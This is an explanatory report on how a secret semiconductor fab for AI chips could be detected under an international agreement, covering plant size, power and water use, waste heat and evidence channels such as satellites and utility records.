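# Detecting a secret semiconductor fab: satellite, utility, emissions, procurement and human evidence

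## What a chip fab is and what it means to hide one

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. An undeclared fab, also called a secret or hidden fab, is one that a state has not reported under an agreement that requires it to report its fabs. Researchers have proposed such agreements for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The proposals raise the questions of whether a state could build and run a fab without other states finding out, and what would give it away.

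### How a fab works

A fab makes chips by repeating a short cycle of steps many times on the same wafer. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes the steps. A machine deposits a thin layer of material across the whole wafer, which is usually 300 mm wide. Another machine coats that layer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light onto the resist through a photomask, which works like a stencil of the circuit. Developing the resist leaves a pattern of gaps in it, and an etching tool removes the material under the gaps. The fab washes off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and starts on the next layer. Between rounds, other tools implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or polish the surface flat with a chemical slurry. The early rounds form the transistors, and the later ones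 form the metal wiring between them.

Fabrication alone takes hundreds of steps. NIST's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment Modernization and Expansion of Existing Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities*, a review by the US standards agency, estimates that the whole route from design to production takes thousands of steps and sometimes more than 90 days. Nearly every step uses something the fab has to buy, and many leave something it has to get rid of. Analysts call an observable trace of this activity a signature. The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month.

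A finished wafer must still be made into working AI chips, normally at a different plant that cuts it up, tests the pieces and packages the good ones. Packaging for AI also combines the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three firms make, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). So a state with a secret fab for processors would also have to hide, divert or stockpile memory, and find somewhere to do the packaging.

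Each generation of chip-making process is called a node and is named in nanometres (nm). The name used to match a length on the chip but no longer does, and Grunewald and Phenicie compare it to 4G and 5G in mobile networks. Transistors of the 3 nm class, for example, have fins about 5 nm wide. A smaller node fits more transistors in the same area. Below, "leading-edge" means about the 5 nm class or smaller, and "mid-node" means roughly 7 to 28 nm. The US chip subsidy programme, by contrast, reserved "leading-edge" for whatever process was most advanced and called plants working at up to 28 nm "current-generation", so the same fab can have different labels in different documents.

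In practice, leading-edge and mid-node fabs differ mainly in their lithography machines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for the finer layers use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which prints finer features in fewer steps. A fab without EUV can still make fine patterns by splitting one layer across several masks and exposures. This adds steps and creates more chances for defects, but it is good enough for 7 nm-class chips. Leading-edge fabs normally use EUV, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines. The builder of a hidden leading-edge fab would therefore need equipment from a supplier that knows all its past and present customers. A mid-node fab can run on DUV machines, which are far more common.

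The building exists mainly to keep dirt and vibration away from these tools. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a structure about 21 metres tall with four levels, only one of which is used to make chips. That level is the cleanroom, the filtered and temperature-controlled space that holds more than 1,200 tools. Most chip cleanrooms meet international classes that allow between 352 and 35,200 particles of half a micrometre or larger in a cubic metre of air. Fans and filters sit above the cleanroom. The subfab below it holds thousands of pumps, transformers and power cabinets, and large pipes that carry gases, liquids and exhaust to and from the tools. The lowest level holds electrical panels, chillers, compressors and the main pipes. Intel builds the floor on the lithography side from extra-thick concrete and steel, because small vibrations would disturb the machines there.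 At other companies, subfab equipment can stand above or around the cleanroom as well as under it, according to an interview from SEMI, the industry's trade association.

A fab also needs supporting facilities nearby. NIST's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* lists those planned for four very large memory-chip fabs in New York State. Each fab would get its own central utilities building, its own electrical yard and substation, stores for hazardous chemicals and gases, water-treatment works, and a yard with columns 52 metres tall that separate nitrogen, oxygen and argon from air. Together, these facilities would cover about twice as much ground as the fabs. A smaller plant could buy some of these services from outside, but it would still need a source of clean water, steady power and pure gases.

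### Why an agreement on AI chips would have to rule out secret fabs

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, an agreement can restrain AI development through hardware either by ensuring that nobody has the necessary chips or by letting owners keep them and checking how they are used. Both approaches require knowing where the chips are. This is relatively easy for new chips, since the most advanced come from fewer than 20 facilities (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) and inspectors can follow them from there to a data centre. Chips from an undeclared fab would never enter the register, so inspectors would not know to look for them, and the chips could go to secret data centres, which can be very hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge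 that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They also observe that if every new chip enters a monitored facility, the search for hidden data centres is needed only when the agreement starts. With a secret fab in operation, the search would have to continue indefinitely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) accordingly includes surveillance for new fab construction among its measures. Most of this literature doubts that a state could secretly produce frontier chips today, but *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the speculative possibility of a manufacturing method that does not need massive fabs, which would make production much harder to track.

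### What "hidden" can mean

People use "secret fab" for at least three situations, and the evidence that would expose each one is different.

A fab's site can be unknown, so that nobody outside the project has a reason to look at the valley or stretch of tunnel where it is hidden. The analyst then has to search for it.

A fab can be hidden in a known building by disguising its purpose. The building may appear on maps and tax rolls, with a sign at the gate for a display-panel factory. The analyst then has to distinguish the fab from its confusers, which are legitimate facilities with similar signatures, and searching harder helps little. Giving a plant with substations and gas yards a cover story looks easier than keeping it out of sight.

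A plant may be publicly known as a fab while someone lies about who owns it or which process it runs. A shell company may hold the shares for a firm under sanctions, or a government may report a plant as a 28 nm fab, which might put it outside the rules, when it is making 7 nm chips. Satellite images are of little use in these cases because they mostly confirm that the plant is a fab, which is already known. Company records, tool deliveries and the chips themselves are more promising evidence.

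All three count as hiding a fab here, but unreported production inside a fab that a state has declared and opened to inspection does not. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, treats that problem separately because inspectors already have access. They can put instruments on the machines, monitor what enters and leaves, and compare the rooms with the building plans, none of which is possible at an undeclared site. The distinction seems to matter in practice, because nuclear inspectors whose system centred on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

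### From noticing a site to proving the case

"Detection" can also mean several things. The easiest is noticing a site, meaning that an analyst picks it out for a closer look. A large new industrial building with a heavy power supply is enough for that, and most such buildings will turn out not to be secret fabs.

To identify a site as a fab, an analyst has to rule out other facilities with similar features. Display factories, solar-cell plants and some drug factories also have cleanrooms, and data centres also need a great deal of power and cooling.

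Establishing the node and the output is harder still. Both depend on which lithography machines are inside, how many there are, and how well the process runs. Even a correct figure for wafer starts leaves a wide range of possible output, because yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, can vary so much. When 3 nm production began, reported yields were 10–20% at Samsung and 60–80% at Taiwan's TSMC, according to Grunewald and Phenicie. With the same number of wafers and chips of the same size, TSMC's process would produce three to eight times as many working chips. A secret fab's yield might well be near the bottom of such a range, since it would have no outside help and no customers to complain.

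Arms control has an example of the delay this can cause. Russia developed a missile that broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the United States did not accuse it until about five years after development began. On Baker's reading of the official American account, the United States may have been unable to recognise the missile as a violation until the later stages of its tests.

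The last result is proof that persuades allies, neutral members of the agreement and an international inspectorate. This depends more on how much evidence the analyst can show them than on how much the analyst knows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts national intelligence among the useful layers of verification, but lists as a drawback that it is harder for third parties to verify.

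The evidence for any of these results comes through a fairly small number of channels:

- Satellite images show a building's shape, its construction and its cooling equipment, and infrared images show its heat.
- Utility data can reveal a large demand for power and water that hardly falls at night.
- Air sampling may pick up process gases that escape abatement, the equipment that destroys or captures them before they leave the exhaust stack.
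- Procurement and customs records can connect machines, spare parts and chemicals with a buyer.
- Financial records may expose payments too large for the business that supposedly made them.
- Open-source investigation uses information that anyone can find or buy, such as tenders, company filings and job adverts.
- Human sources, who include recruited agents, defectors, whistleblowers and careless insiders, can describe what happens indoors.
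- Interception and hacking give a state access to the builder's own messages and files.
- Inspections put people inside the building, if the host lets them in.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts verification methods by how much cooperation they require. It uses "national technical means" for everything that a state can do without the suspect's permission, including its dealings with whistleblowers. The older, narrower sense, which covers only a state's own satellites, sensors and interception, is more useful here. For undeclared fabs, Baker would use national technical means to look for construction, suppliers' sales to find signs of undeclared purchases, and challenge inspections, which are visits to particular suspect sites, to resolve suspicions.

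An invented case shows how an analyst can gather most of the evidence for a secret fab and still be unable to prove it exists. A country has joined an agreement and declared four fabs. After an afternoon of looking through commercial satellite images, an analyst in another country's intelligence service notices a new plant outside a provincial city, with a long windowless hall, a substation, a water-treatment works and a row of tall gas columns. The plant is not one of the four declared fabs.

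The company register lists the owner's business as display panels. Display factories also have cleanrooms and use plenty of nitrogen, so the images fit a display factory about as well as they fit a fab. Some months later the company advertises for engineers who have polished 300 mm silicon wafers, a skill of little use in making panels on sheets of glass. The analyst is now fairly sure that the plant is a fab. Then the service recruits an engineer who works there. She reports DUV machines, a 7 nm-class process and about 5,000 wafer starts per month. She has never seen the yield figures, so the analyst can still only guess how many working chips the plant makes.

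The analyst's government takes the matter to the other members of the agreement. It shows them images that would also fit a display factory, and a copy of a job advert that the company has since deleted and now calls a recruiter's mistake. It can't identify the engineer, who would go to prison. The accused government repeats that the plant makes display panels and refuses a visit on grounds of commercial secrecy. The meeting leaves members' views roughly unchanged, and only those that already trusted the accusing government believe it.

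The drafters of an agreement could narrow this gap. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation other states may presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. The other members could then act on the closed gate, which they can see for themselves, without having to trust the engineer's report.

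## How big a secret fab would have to be

The size of a secret fab depends on how many AI chips its owner needs, which may be far fewer than a commercial fab makes. Companies build huge fabs mainly because wafers cost less to make in them. The Memory Guy's *Why are NAND Flash Fabs so Huge?*, a blog post about flash-memory plants, reports a cost model from the consultancy IC Knowledge in which a wafer costs 50% more at a plant with 8,000 wafer starts per month than at one with a million. The extra cost would ruin a company that competes on price, but a government that wants chips outside an agreement could probably accept it. Chip History's *The Chip Insider*, an older industry newsletter, calls the reasons for building fabs with 100,000 monthly starts "mostly managerial". For instance, breakdowns and rush orders disrupt a big fab less.

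The number of chips a cheating state would want is much less certain. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 AI chips, according to Grunewald and Phenicie. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100) for a secret Chinese project, before any allowance for detection. That project would divert existing chips rather than make its own, but the figure gives an idea of the scale. The calculations below use 100,000 and one million chips a year. A million would be about 5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report worldwide.

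### From chips to wafers

The H100's processor has an area of 814 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A standard approximation gives the number of whole chips, N, that fit on a round wafer:

N = πd² / (4S) − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by S, and the second subtracts the chips that would hang over the edge. With d = 300 mm and S = 814 mm², the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate chips per wafer.

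At 50% yield, 31.5 of the 63 chips on each wafer work. Making one million working chips a year then takes about 32,000 wafers, or some 2,650 wafer starts per month. A secret fab's yield might be much lower. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, cites yields as low as 20% for the 5 nm process that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is developing without EUV.

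| Working chips per year | Yield | Wafers per year | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 32,000 | 2,650 |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 79,000 | 6,600 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 3,200 | 265 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 7,900 | 660 |

These numbers are all small by industry standards. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts Intel's Fab 52 at around 40,000 wafer starts per month when fully equipped, and TSMC's first 3 nm process at around 60,000 by the end of 2023. TSMC's *Fab Capacity* page gives the company's total capacity in 2025 as more than 17 million wafers, so the 32,000 wafers needed for a million chips would be about 0.2% of it.

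Industry forecasts support a similar estimate. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that SMIC could start 45,000 wafers per month at 7 nm and below. It calculated that a single-digit percentage of that capacity could produce more than a million processors for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The 2,650 starts in the table are about 6% of that capacity.

Analysts who compare such figures with published statistics need to check the units. The OECD usually converts capacity to 8-inch (200 mm) wafers, which have less than half the area of 300 mm wafers, so a plant with 2,650 starts of 300 mm wafers would appear in its tables with nearly 6,000.

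Yield depends partly on chip design. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and any defect ruins the chip it lands on, so the yield is e^(−DS), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and S is the chip's area. For an 814 mm² chip, a 50% yield means about one defect per 12 cm², and a 20% yield means about one per 5 cm². A builder with the higher defect rate could halve the size of the chip. About 140 of the smaller chips fit on a wafer and 45% of them would work, giving roughly 63 good chips. These have as much working silicon as 31 full-size chips, while the original design would have produced fewer than 13. The builder would have to join more chips together, but would need less than half as many wafers. Designers can also switch off faulty parts of a chip and use the rest. A hidden plant with a poor process could therefore be smaller than the 20% rows suggest.

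These calculations leave out memory, which may be the larger problem. Patel and colleagues calculated that 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory were enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, each of which contains two processor chips. That is about four stacks per processor chip. A million processor chips a year would therefore need about 4 million stacks, twice what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main maker of this memory, to produce in 2026.

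### Why the plant does not shrink in proportion

A fab with a tenth of the output needs much more than a tenth of the equipment, because nobody can install a fraction of a machine. The number of machines needed of each kind is the yearly workload divided by one machine's yearly capacity, rounded up.

Lithography is a good example. Fedasiuk and Torres give a modern DUV scanner a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million wafer passes a year. They count more than 80 lithography steps in a 7 nm chip, and a DUV machine has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. That makes roughly 90 to 120 passes per wafer. At 32,000 wafers a year, the plant needs 3 to 4 million passes, which is work for two scanners at the ceiling, or three or four at half that pace. At 3,200 wafers a year, the work would fill about a seventh of one scanner. The plant still has to have that scanner, and probably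 a second, since otherwise one breakdown would stop all production. (In practice some layers run on simpler scanners, so a plant needs several types.)

The same holds for every other tool in the fab. Researchers who study factory scheduling use a standard simulated fab called SMT2020. According to *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), it has 1,314 machines, and each of its products goes through 242 to 583 steps. Wafers return to the same kinds of machine repeatedly, so there are far fewer kinds than steps. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) counts 105 groups of machines in SMT2020 and 103 in an older model of a 300 mm fab.

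One machine from each group makes about 105, a reasonable minimum for a complete process. Two of each, so that no single failure stops the line, makes 210. Neither model describes an AI-chip plant. The second paper points out that in real fabs some machines in a group can't do every job the others can, which would raise the minimum. The minimum would be lower for a plant that makes one product, because it would have less variety to handle.

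The nearest real example is Rapidus, a Japanese company building a small 2 nm fab in Hokkaido. ServeTheHome's *Rapidus starts 2nm gate all around prototype production at IIM-1* reports that it had more than 200 machines running when it began making prototypes in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027* also reports that the company must install and calibrate more than 200 machines for 2 nm production, which is planned to start at 6,000 wafers per month and grow to 25,000.

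The plant's small size did not make it quick to build. Site work started in September 2023 and the pilot line started in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. A very large fab in Taiwan took about the same 19 months, according to a talk by Herbert Blaschitz of the fab builder Exyte, reported by Semiconductor Digest.

The supporting systems have minimum sizes too. Fans and filters have to clean the air throughout the cleanroom whether or not the tools are running. Water for rinsing wafers must be as pure in a small plant as in a large one, so a small plant still needs every stage of treatment, with standby pumps. Researchers at MIT likewise found that a single academic research facility for 300 mm wafers would need at least ten times as much semiconductor research as any US university has ever managed. They considered a few 200 mm facilities entirely feasible,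 but toolmakers design the machines for advanced processes around 300 mm wafers.

### How the node changes the size

Three Nvidia processors of almost the same area show how much the process node matters. The V100 (815 mm², 12 nm class) has a peak speed of 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the A100 (826 mm², 7 nm class) 312 trillion, and the H100 (814 mm², 5 nm class) 989 trillion, so matching one H100 takes about three A100s or eight V100s. At 50% yield, producing the equivalent of a million H100s a year takes 2,650 wafer starts per month with the H100 design, about 8,400 with the A100 and about 21,000 with the V100. Part of the gain comes from better chip design, so a builder who used a newer design on an older process would need somewhat fewer wafers than the A100 and V100 figures suggest.

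Mid-node wafers can also take more work to make. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with its best EUV machines. The extra exposures and the steps that go with them require more tools and energy per wafer.

A builder without EUV could try to make 5 nm-class chips with DUV machines, but the gain looks small. At the 20% yield reported for SMIC's process, a million H100-like chips a year would require 6,600 wafer starts per month. Producing the same computing power in A100-like 7 nm chips at 50% yield would require 8,400, with fewer exposures per wafer. An EUV plant could be about a third the size of a 7 nm plant for the same computing power, but the builder would have to get the machines from ASML or develop its own. A hidden mid-node fab therefore seems more likely, even though it would be larger.

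Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs for frontier AI chips are infeasible today because they would have to be too complex and too large, but that they will become feasible as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. Complexity is a real obstacle. Scher and Thiergart also judge that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", though a supply chain is much more than one fab. Size is a weaker obstacle, at least for a state that can accept 7 nm chips and a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents a year. A fall in the computing power needed would also give the builder only limited help, because the plant can't shrink far below 100 to 200 tools however few chips it makes.

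### Three reference plants

Plant A is a commercial-scale leading-edge fab. In his talk, Blaschitz described a typical large new fab as having 40,000 m² of cleanroom and 2,000 process tools, or 20 m² per tool, at a total cost above $20 billion. We can estimate the output of a fab this size from TSMC's Fab 18. AnandTech's *TSMC Starts to Build Fab 18* gives the original three-phase plan as 950,000 m² of floor, including more than 160,000 m² of cleanroom, and TSMC expected it to produce over a million wafers a year. That is about 1,900 m² of cleanroom per 1,000 monthly wafer starts, so 40,000 m² would support about 20,000 wafer starts a month. Plant A is not especially large, since each phase of Fab 18 as built has 58,000 m² of cleanroom, about double a standard logic fab, according to I-Connect007's *TSMC Holds 3nm Volume Production and Capacity Expansion Ceremony*.

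Plant B is a small 7 nm-class fab that makes only AI chips, with 2,650 wafer starts per month. Scaling down from plant A gives about 250 tools. Rounding up to whole tools adds about half a tool for each of the 105 groups, for a total of about 300. At 20 m² each, they need 6,000 m² of cleanroom. TSMC's five-phase site at Kaohsiung will have 280,000 m², 47 times as much, according to a company statement posted on SemiWiki.

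If plant B's chips perform like the A100, a year's production equals about 315,000 H100s at 50% yield and about 125,000 at 20%. Its tools would cost a little over $2 billion at the average price implied by Blaschitz's figures. That estimate is probably too high for this plant because the average includes EUV machines. A plant making 100,000 chips a year would have a tenth of plant B's output but would still need roughly 105 to 210 tools, a third to two-thirds as many.

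Plant C has the same equipment as plant B but sits inside an existing industrial complex, such as a display factory or an older chip fab, and shares its power, water, gases and offices. It could occupy several linked buildings instead of one large hall. SMIC, for example, has two fabs joined by a bridge with an overhead track that carries wafers between them, and SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes the pair as effectively one fab.

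The total floor areas in the table are rougher than the other figures. Those for plants A and B are based on Fab 18's ratio of about six square metres of floor per square metre of cleanroom. This probably understates plant B's floor area, because its supporting systems shrink less than its cleanroom. The figure for plant C includes only the cleanroom and three more levels of the same size for air handling, pumps and pipes.

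| Plant | Cleanroom | Total floor area | Wafer starts per month | Process tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: commercial-scale leading-edge fab | 40,000 m² | about 240,000 m² | about 20,000 | about 2,000, including EUV |
| B: small mid-node fab making only AI chips | 6,000 m² | about 36,000 m² | 2,650 | about 300, DUV only |
| C: plant B inside an existing industrial complex | 6,000 m² | about 24,000 m², within existing buildings | 2,650 | about 300, DUV only |

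## Electricity, water and waste heat

A fab uses electricity and clean water around the clock and releases heat and wastewater. Few other buildings do this on the scale of Plant A, but Plant B's scale is less unusual, so power use is weaker evidence of a small secret fab than the size of commercial fabs would suggest.

### Where the electricity goes

Less than half of a fab's electricity runs the machines that process wafers. For Micron's planned memory-chip fabs in New York State, the CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement for Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project* (2025) projects that production tools will use 41%. Air conditioning and water treatment will use 31%, nitrogen and other gas systems 24%, and offices and everything else 4%. *The environmental impact of IC chip manufacturing* (Rolin, 2025) presents a model of a 28 nm logic fab from the Belgian research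 centre imec. The model's carbon figures imply that tools use about 49% of the electricity and chillers 18%.

A typical tool draws between 5 and 50 kilowatts, according to Rolin. Etching tools and many deposition tools work in a vacuum, so part of that power goes to pumps in the subfab, which run whether or not a wafer is in the chamber.

EUV machines draw far more, up to a megawatt each, because they waste nearly all the light they make. A powerful infrared laser heats tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light, and mirrors guide the light to the wafer. According to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024), the current design has ten mirrors, each of which absorbs more than 30% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% remains after all ten. The paper proposes a simpler design that would need about 80 kilowatts. A dozen current EUV machines use roughly as much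 power as all of plant B.

A fab's electricity demand hardly falls at night. Fabs run at all hours to earn back the cost of their tools, and much of the load would continue even if production stopped. *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* (2023) reports that cleanrooms change their air about a hundred times an hour and use some 50 times as much energy as ordinary commercial space. If the fans stopped, dust would settle on the tools, and the fab would have to clean and retest them before making good chips again. Demand varies mainly by season, because chillers use more power in summer.

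### How much the reference plants would draw

Each phase of TSMC's Arizona site is a very large fab. The CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) puts the demand of each phase at 2.85 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of 119 megawatts (MW). Three phases would draw 356 MW. Micron's first New York fab would use 3,261 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 372 MW, and all four planned fabs would draw about 1,800 MW. Fortune (2024) quotes a rule of thumb from the equipment maker Schneider Electric that a large fab draws about 100 MW.

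Figures for energy per wafer come mostly from imec, whose researchers model a high-volume fab step by step. *Cradle-to-gate Life Cycle Assessment of CMOS Logic* (Gallagher, Rolin and Ragnarsson, 2023) describes the method, which covers nodes from 28 nm down to generations still in development. Rolin's figures imply about 900 kilowatt-hours per wafer at 28 nm, and slides SEMI published in 2024 imply about 2,000 at 3 nm. Making a 7 nm-class wafer without EUV probably takes an amount between the two.

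There are three ways to turn these figures into loads for plants A and B, and they disagree widely.

| Basis of the estimate | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per wafer, from imec's model | 55 MW | 3–7 MW |
| Power per tool | 110 MW | 13 MW |
| Power per square metre of cleanroom, from Micron's forecast | 270 MW | 40 MW |

The per-wafer estimate is too low for plant B because a small plant has spare capacity on many of its tools, and both the tools and the air handling around them draw power even when the tools are idle.

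The estimate from cleanroom area is probably too high. ConstructConnect gives each Micron fab 600,000 square feet (about 55,700 m²) of cleanroom, which works out to 6.7 kilowatts per square metre. That figure comes from a planning forecast for a memory fab with its own nitrogen plant. A small fab could avoid part of the load by buying liquid nitrogen, but it would then need regular tanker deliveries.

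The middle row assumes that tools average 20 kilowatts and account for 45% of the total, and that plant A also has ten EUV machines at a megawatt each. Its result for plant A is close to both TSMC's 119 MW and the rule of thumb, which is some reason to trust the result for plant B. *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* provides independent support, comparing a typical medium-scale fab to 7,000 or 8,000 American homes, which together use 8 to 10 MW.

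The best single estimate of Plant B's power draw is therefore about 13 MW, and the highest is 40 MW. Plant C needs the same 13 MW for its process, but much of that may pass through equipment its host complex already has.

### The heat balance

Almost all the electricity a fab uses becomes heat, because finished wafers store next to no energy. That heat has to leave through cooling towers, exhaust stacks and walls. Burning natural gas adds more heat. Each phase of TSMC's Arizona site would burn 14,160 therms of gas a day, which releases about 17 MW of heat.

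Large fabs usually get rid of most of their heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, and one megawatt is 86,400 megajoules a day:

86,400 ÷ 2.4 = 36,000 kg, or 36 m³ of water per day for each megawatt

Cooling towers also have to drain some water to keep salts from building up, which typically adds a quarter to a third to the amount they evaporate. Plant A would evaporate about 4,000 m³ a day and plant B about 470 m³, not counting drainage.

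TSMC's figures fit this calculation. At 356 MW, the three phases would evaporate about 12,800 m³ of water a day, and the CHIPS Program Office's assessment estimates that they would return about 13,000 m³ a day less to the sewers than they take from the city. The match is partly luck, because the assessment sets discharge at a flat 80% of demand.

A builder can avoid evaporation by using dry coolers, which work like a car radiator. These need more space and fan power, and they work less well in hot weather. A plant beside a river or the sea can release its heat into the water instead. An underground plant would have to bring its heat to the surface.

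### Process water and what comes out of the drains

Rinsing wafers takes more water than cooling does. The rinse water has to be ultrapure, with almost all particles, dissolved salts and organic matter removed. The first Arizona phase is due to take about 18,000 m³ a day from the city, roughly four times what its heat would evaporate.

Micron's first fab would use about 80 m³ of water a day for each megawatt of electrical load, and TSMC's three phases about 180 m³. At those rates, plant B, with a load of 13 MW, would use between 1,000 and 2,400 m³ a day, as much as about 700 to 1,600 American households. A small town's water utility would notice a new customer of that size, but a city's might not. Micron's four fabs would need 48 million gallons (about 182,000 m³) a day, a third more than the local water authority now supplies to all its customers.

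Recycling can remove most of a fab's demand for outside water. Intel's site in Chandler, Arizona, treats more than 9 million gallons (34,000 m³) a day at its own reclamation plant, according to Fortune (2024). TSMC plans to reuse at least 95% of its water in Phoenix once its new reclamation plant opens in 2028. Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025) reports that the three fabs will use 16.4 million gallons a day but need only about 4.2 million (15,900 m³) from the city, which is not much more than the amount that evaporates.

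A data centre with cooling towers takes at most about 45 to 48 m³ of water a day per megawatt, for evaporation and drainage. A fab with little recycling takes two to four times as much, so comparing water and electricity bills would help anyone with access to utility records to tell them apart. But TSMC's planned intake after recycling is about 45 m³ a day per megawatt, so the bills of a fab that recycles as well as that would look like a data centre's.

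The chemicals in the wastewater are more distinctive. The Arizona site will have separate systems to treat fluoride, ammonia, waste acid and tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH), which is used to develop photoresist. Another system will recover sulfuric acid. A data centre would have no reason to discharge these chemicals. But display factories also use TMAH, and solar-cell plants use hydrofluoric acid, so finding either chemical in a river suggests a type of industry but doesn't prove that the source is a fab.

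A foreign government could collect river water downstream if it can get someone to the bank. The sample would reveal little if the plant treats its waste well or sends it to a municipal treatment works, where it mixes with other wastewater. TSMC will collect wastewater containing PFAS, long-lasting fluorine compounds, in closed tanks and send it elsewhere for disposal. A secret plant could remove its most revealing waste by lorry in the same way.

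### What the grid gives away

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that big power users need transmission lines, which are easy to see even in public satellite images. It proposes inspecting any site whose power use is anomalously high. An outside state can look for lines and substations without anyone's permission, and plant A would be hard to supply without them. Burying the line does little to hide the power supply. The utility that will supply Micron plans to run underground 345-kilovolt cables to the site, but it also has to enlarge the substation at the other end.

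Plant B needs no transmission line of its own, because an ordinary 33-kilovolt distribution line carrying about 230 amps can deliver 13 MW. Such lines supply factories, hospitals and small towns everywhere, so the connection would not look unusual from above.

Grid data is most useful in countries that publish it. New York's grid operator publishes forecasts of large new loads, and Micron's first two fabs are the largest it expects by 2030. (Micron has since delayed both by two to three years, according to ConstructConnect.) The first fab alone would use 22% as much electricity as all existing customers in its part of the state. A government hiding a fab would leave it out of published forecasts but would still have to supply the power, and a jump in demand of that size might show up as new power stations or shortages elsewhere.

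Plant B would add less than 1% to the same region's demand, which could easily be lost among the ordinary changes in demand caused by weather and industry. An analyst would need individual customers' records to find it. These could show a steady load at an address where the declared business should be closed at weekends. Koopmanschap and Barten list power monitoring among the methods that need the utility's cooperation. Without it, a foreign service would have to steal the records or recruit someone who can read them, and the same is true of water-meter records.

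### Looking for the heat

In cold or humid weather, the vapour from a cooling tower can condense into a white plume that is visible in ordinary satellite images. But a missing plume proves little. A reporter for AZ Big Media who toured TSMC's Arizona site saw vapour coming from only one of the 11 cooling towers on one roof, which the guide attributed to the site's reuse of its own heat.

Thermal infrared sensors measure radiation from warm surfaces. Free thermal images come from satellites such as Landsat 8, which has a thermal resolution of 100 m (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). Landsat 8 passes over a site every 16 days, and it and its twin, Landsat 9, together provide a pass every 8 days. Landsat 8 can detect differences of a few tenths of a degree between neighbouring pixels, but clouds block its view, and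 it usually passes in mid-morning, when the sun has already begun to warm every roof.

The main problem is pixel size. Suppose the outlets of plant B's cooling towers cover 200 m² and are 10 °C warmer than their surroundings. A Landsat pixel covers 10,000 m², so the outlets raise its average temperature by only 10 × 200 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 °C. The sensor might just detect this difference, but an analyst could not pick it out in an industrial district, where a dark roof and a patch of grass can differ by many degrees.

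Commercial satellites do much better. Teague and colleagues describe HotSat-2, from the British company SatVu, which takes thermal images at 3.5 m resolution by day or night. The same outlets would fill about 16 of its pixels and appear at close to their full 10 °C. Someone still has to point the satellite at the right place, and clouds block its view too. Evaporative towers also release most of their heat as water vapour, which warms the surfaces around them very little. The cooling system carries away most of plant B's 13 MW, so the cleanroom roof may look much like any other. If all that heat left through the roof instead, each square metre would give off about 2 kilowatts, twice the power of strong sunlight.

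Heat spreads out even faster in a river or the sea. Teague and colleagues estimate warming by dividing the heat by the water's flow and heat capacity. Plant B would warm a modest river carrying 50 m³ a second by about 0.06 °C, and plant A would warm it by about 0.5 °C. They put natural variation at 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier ocean basins. Researchers have tracked a warm plume from space for up to 100 km, but it came from a South Korean nuclear power station of about 5,900 MW.

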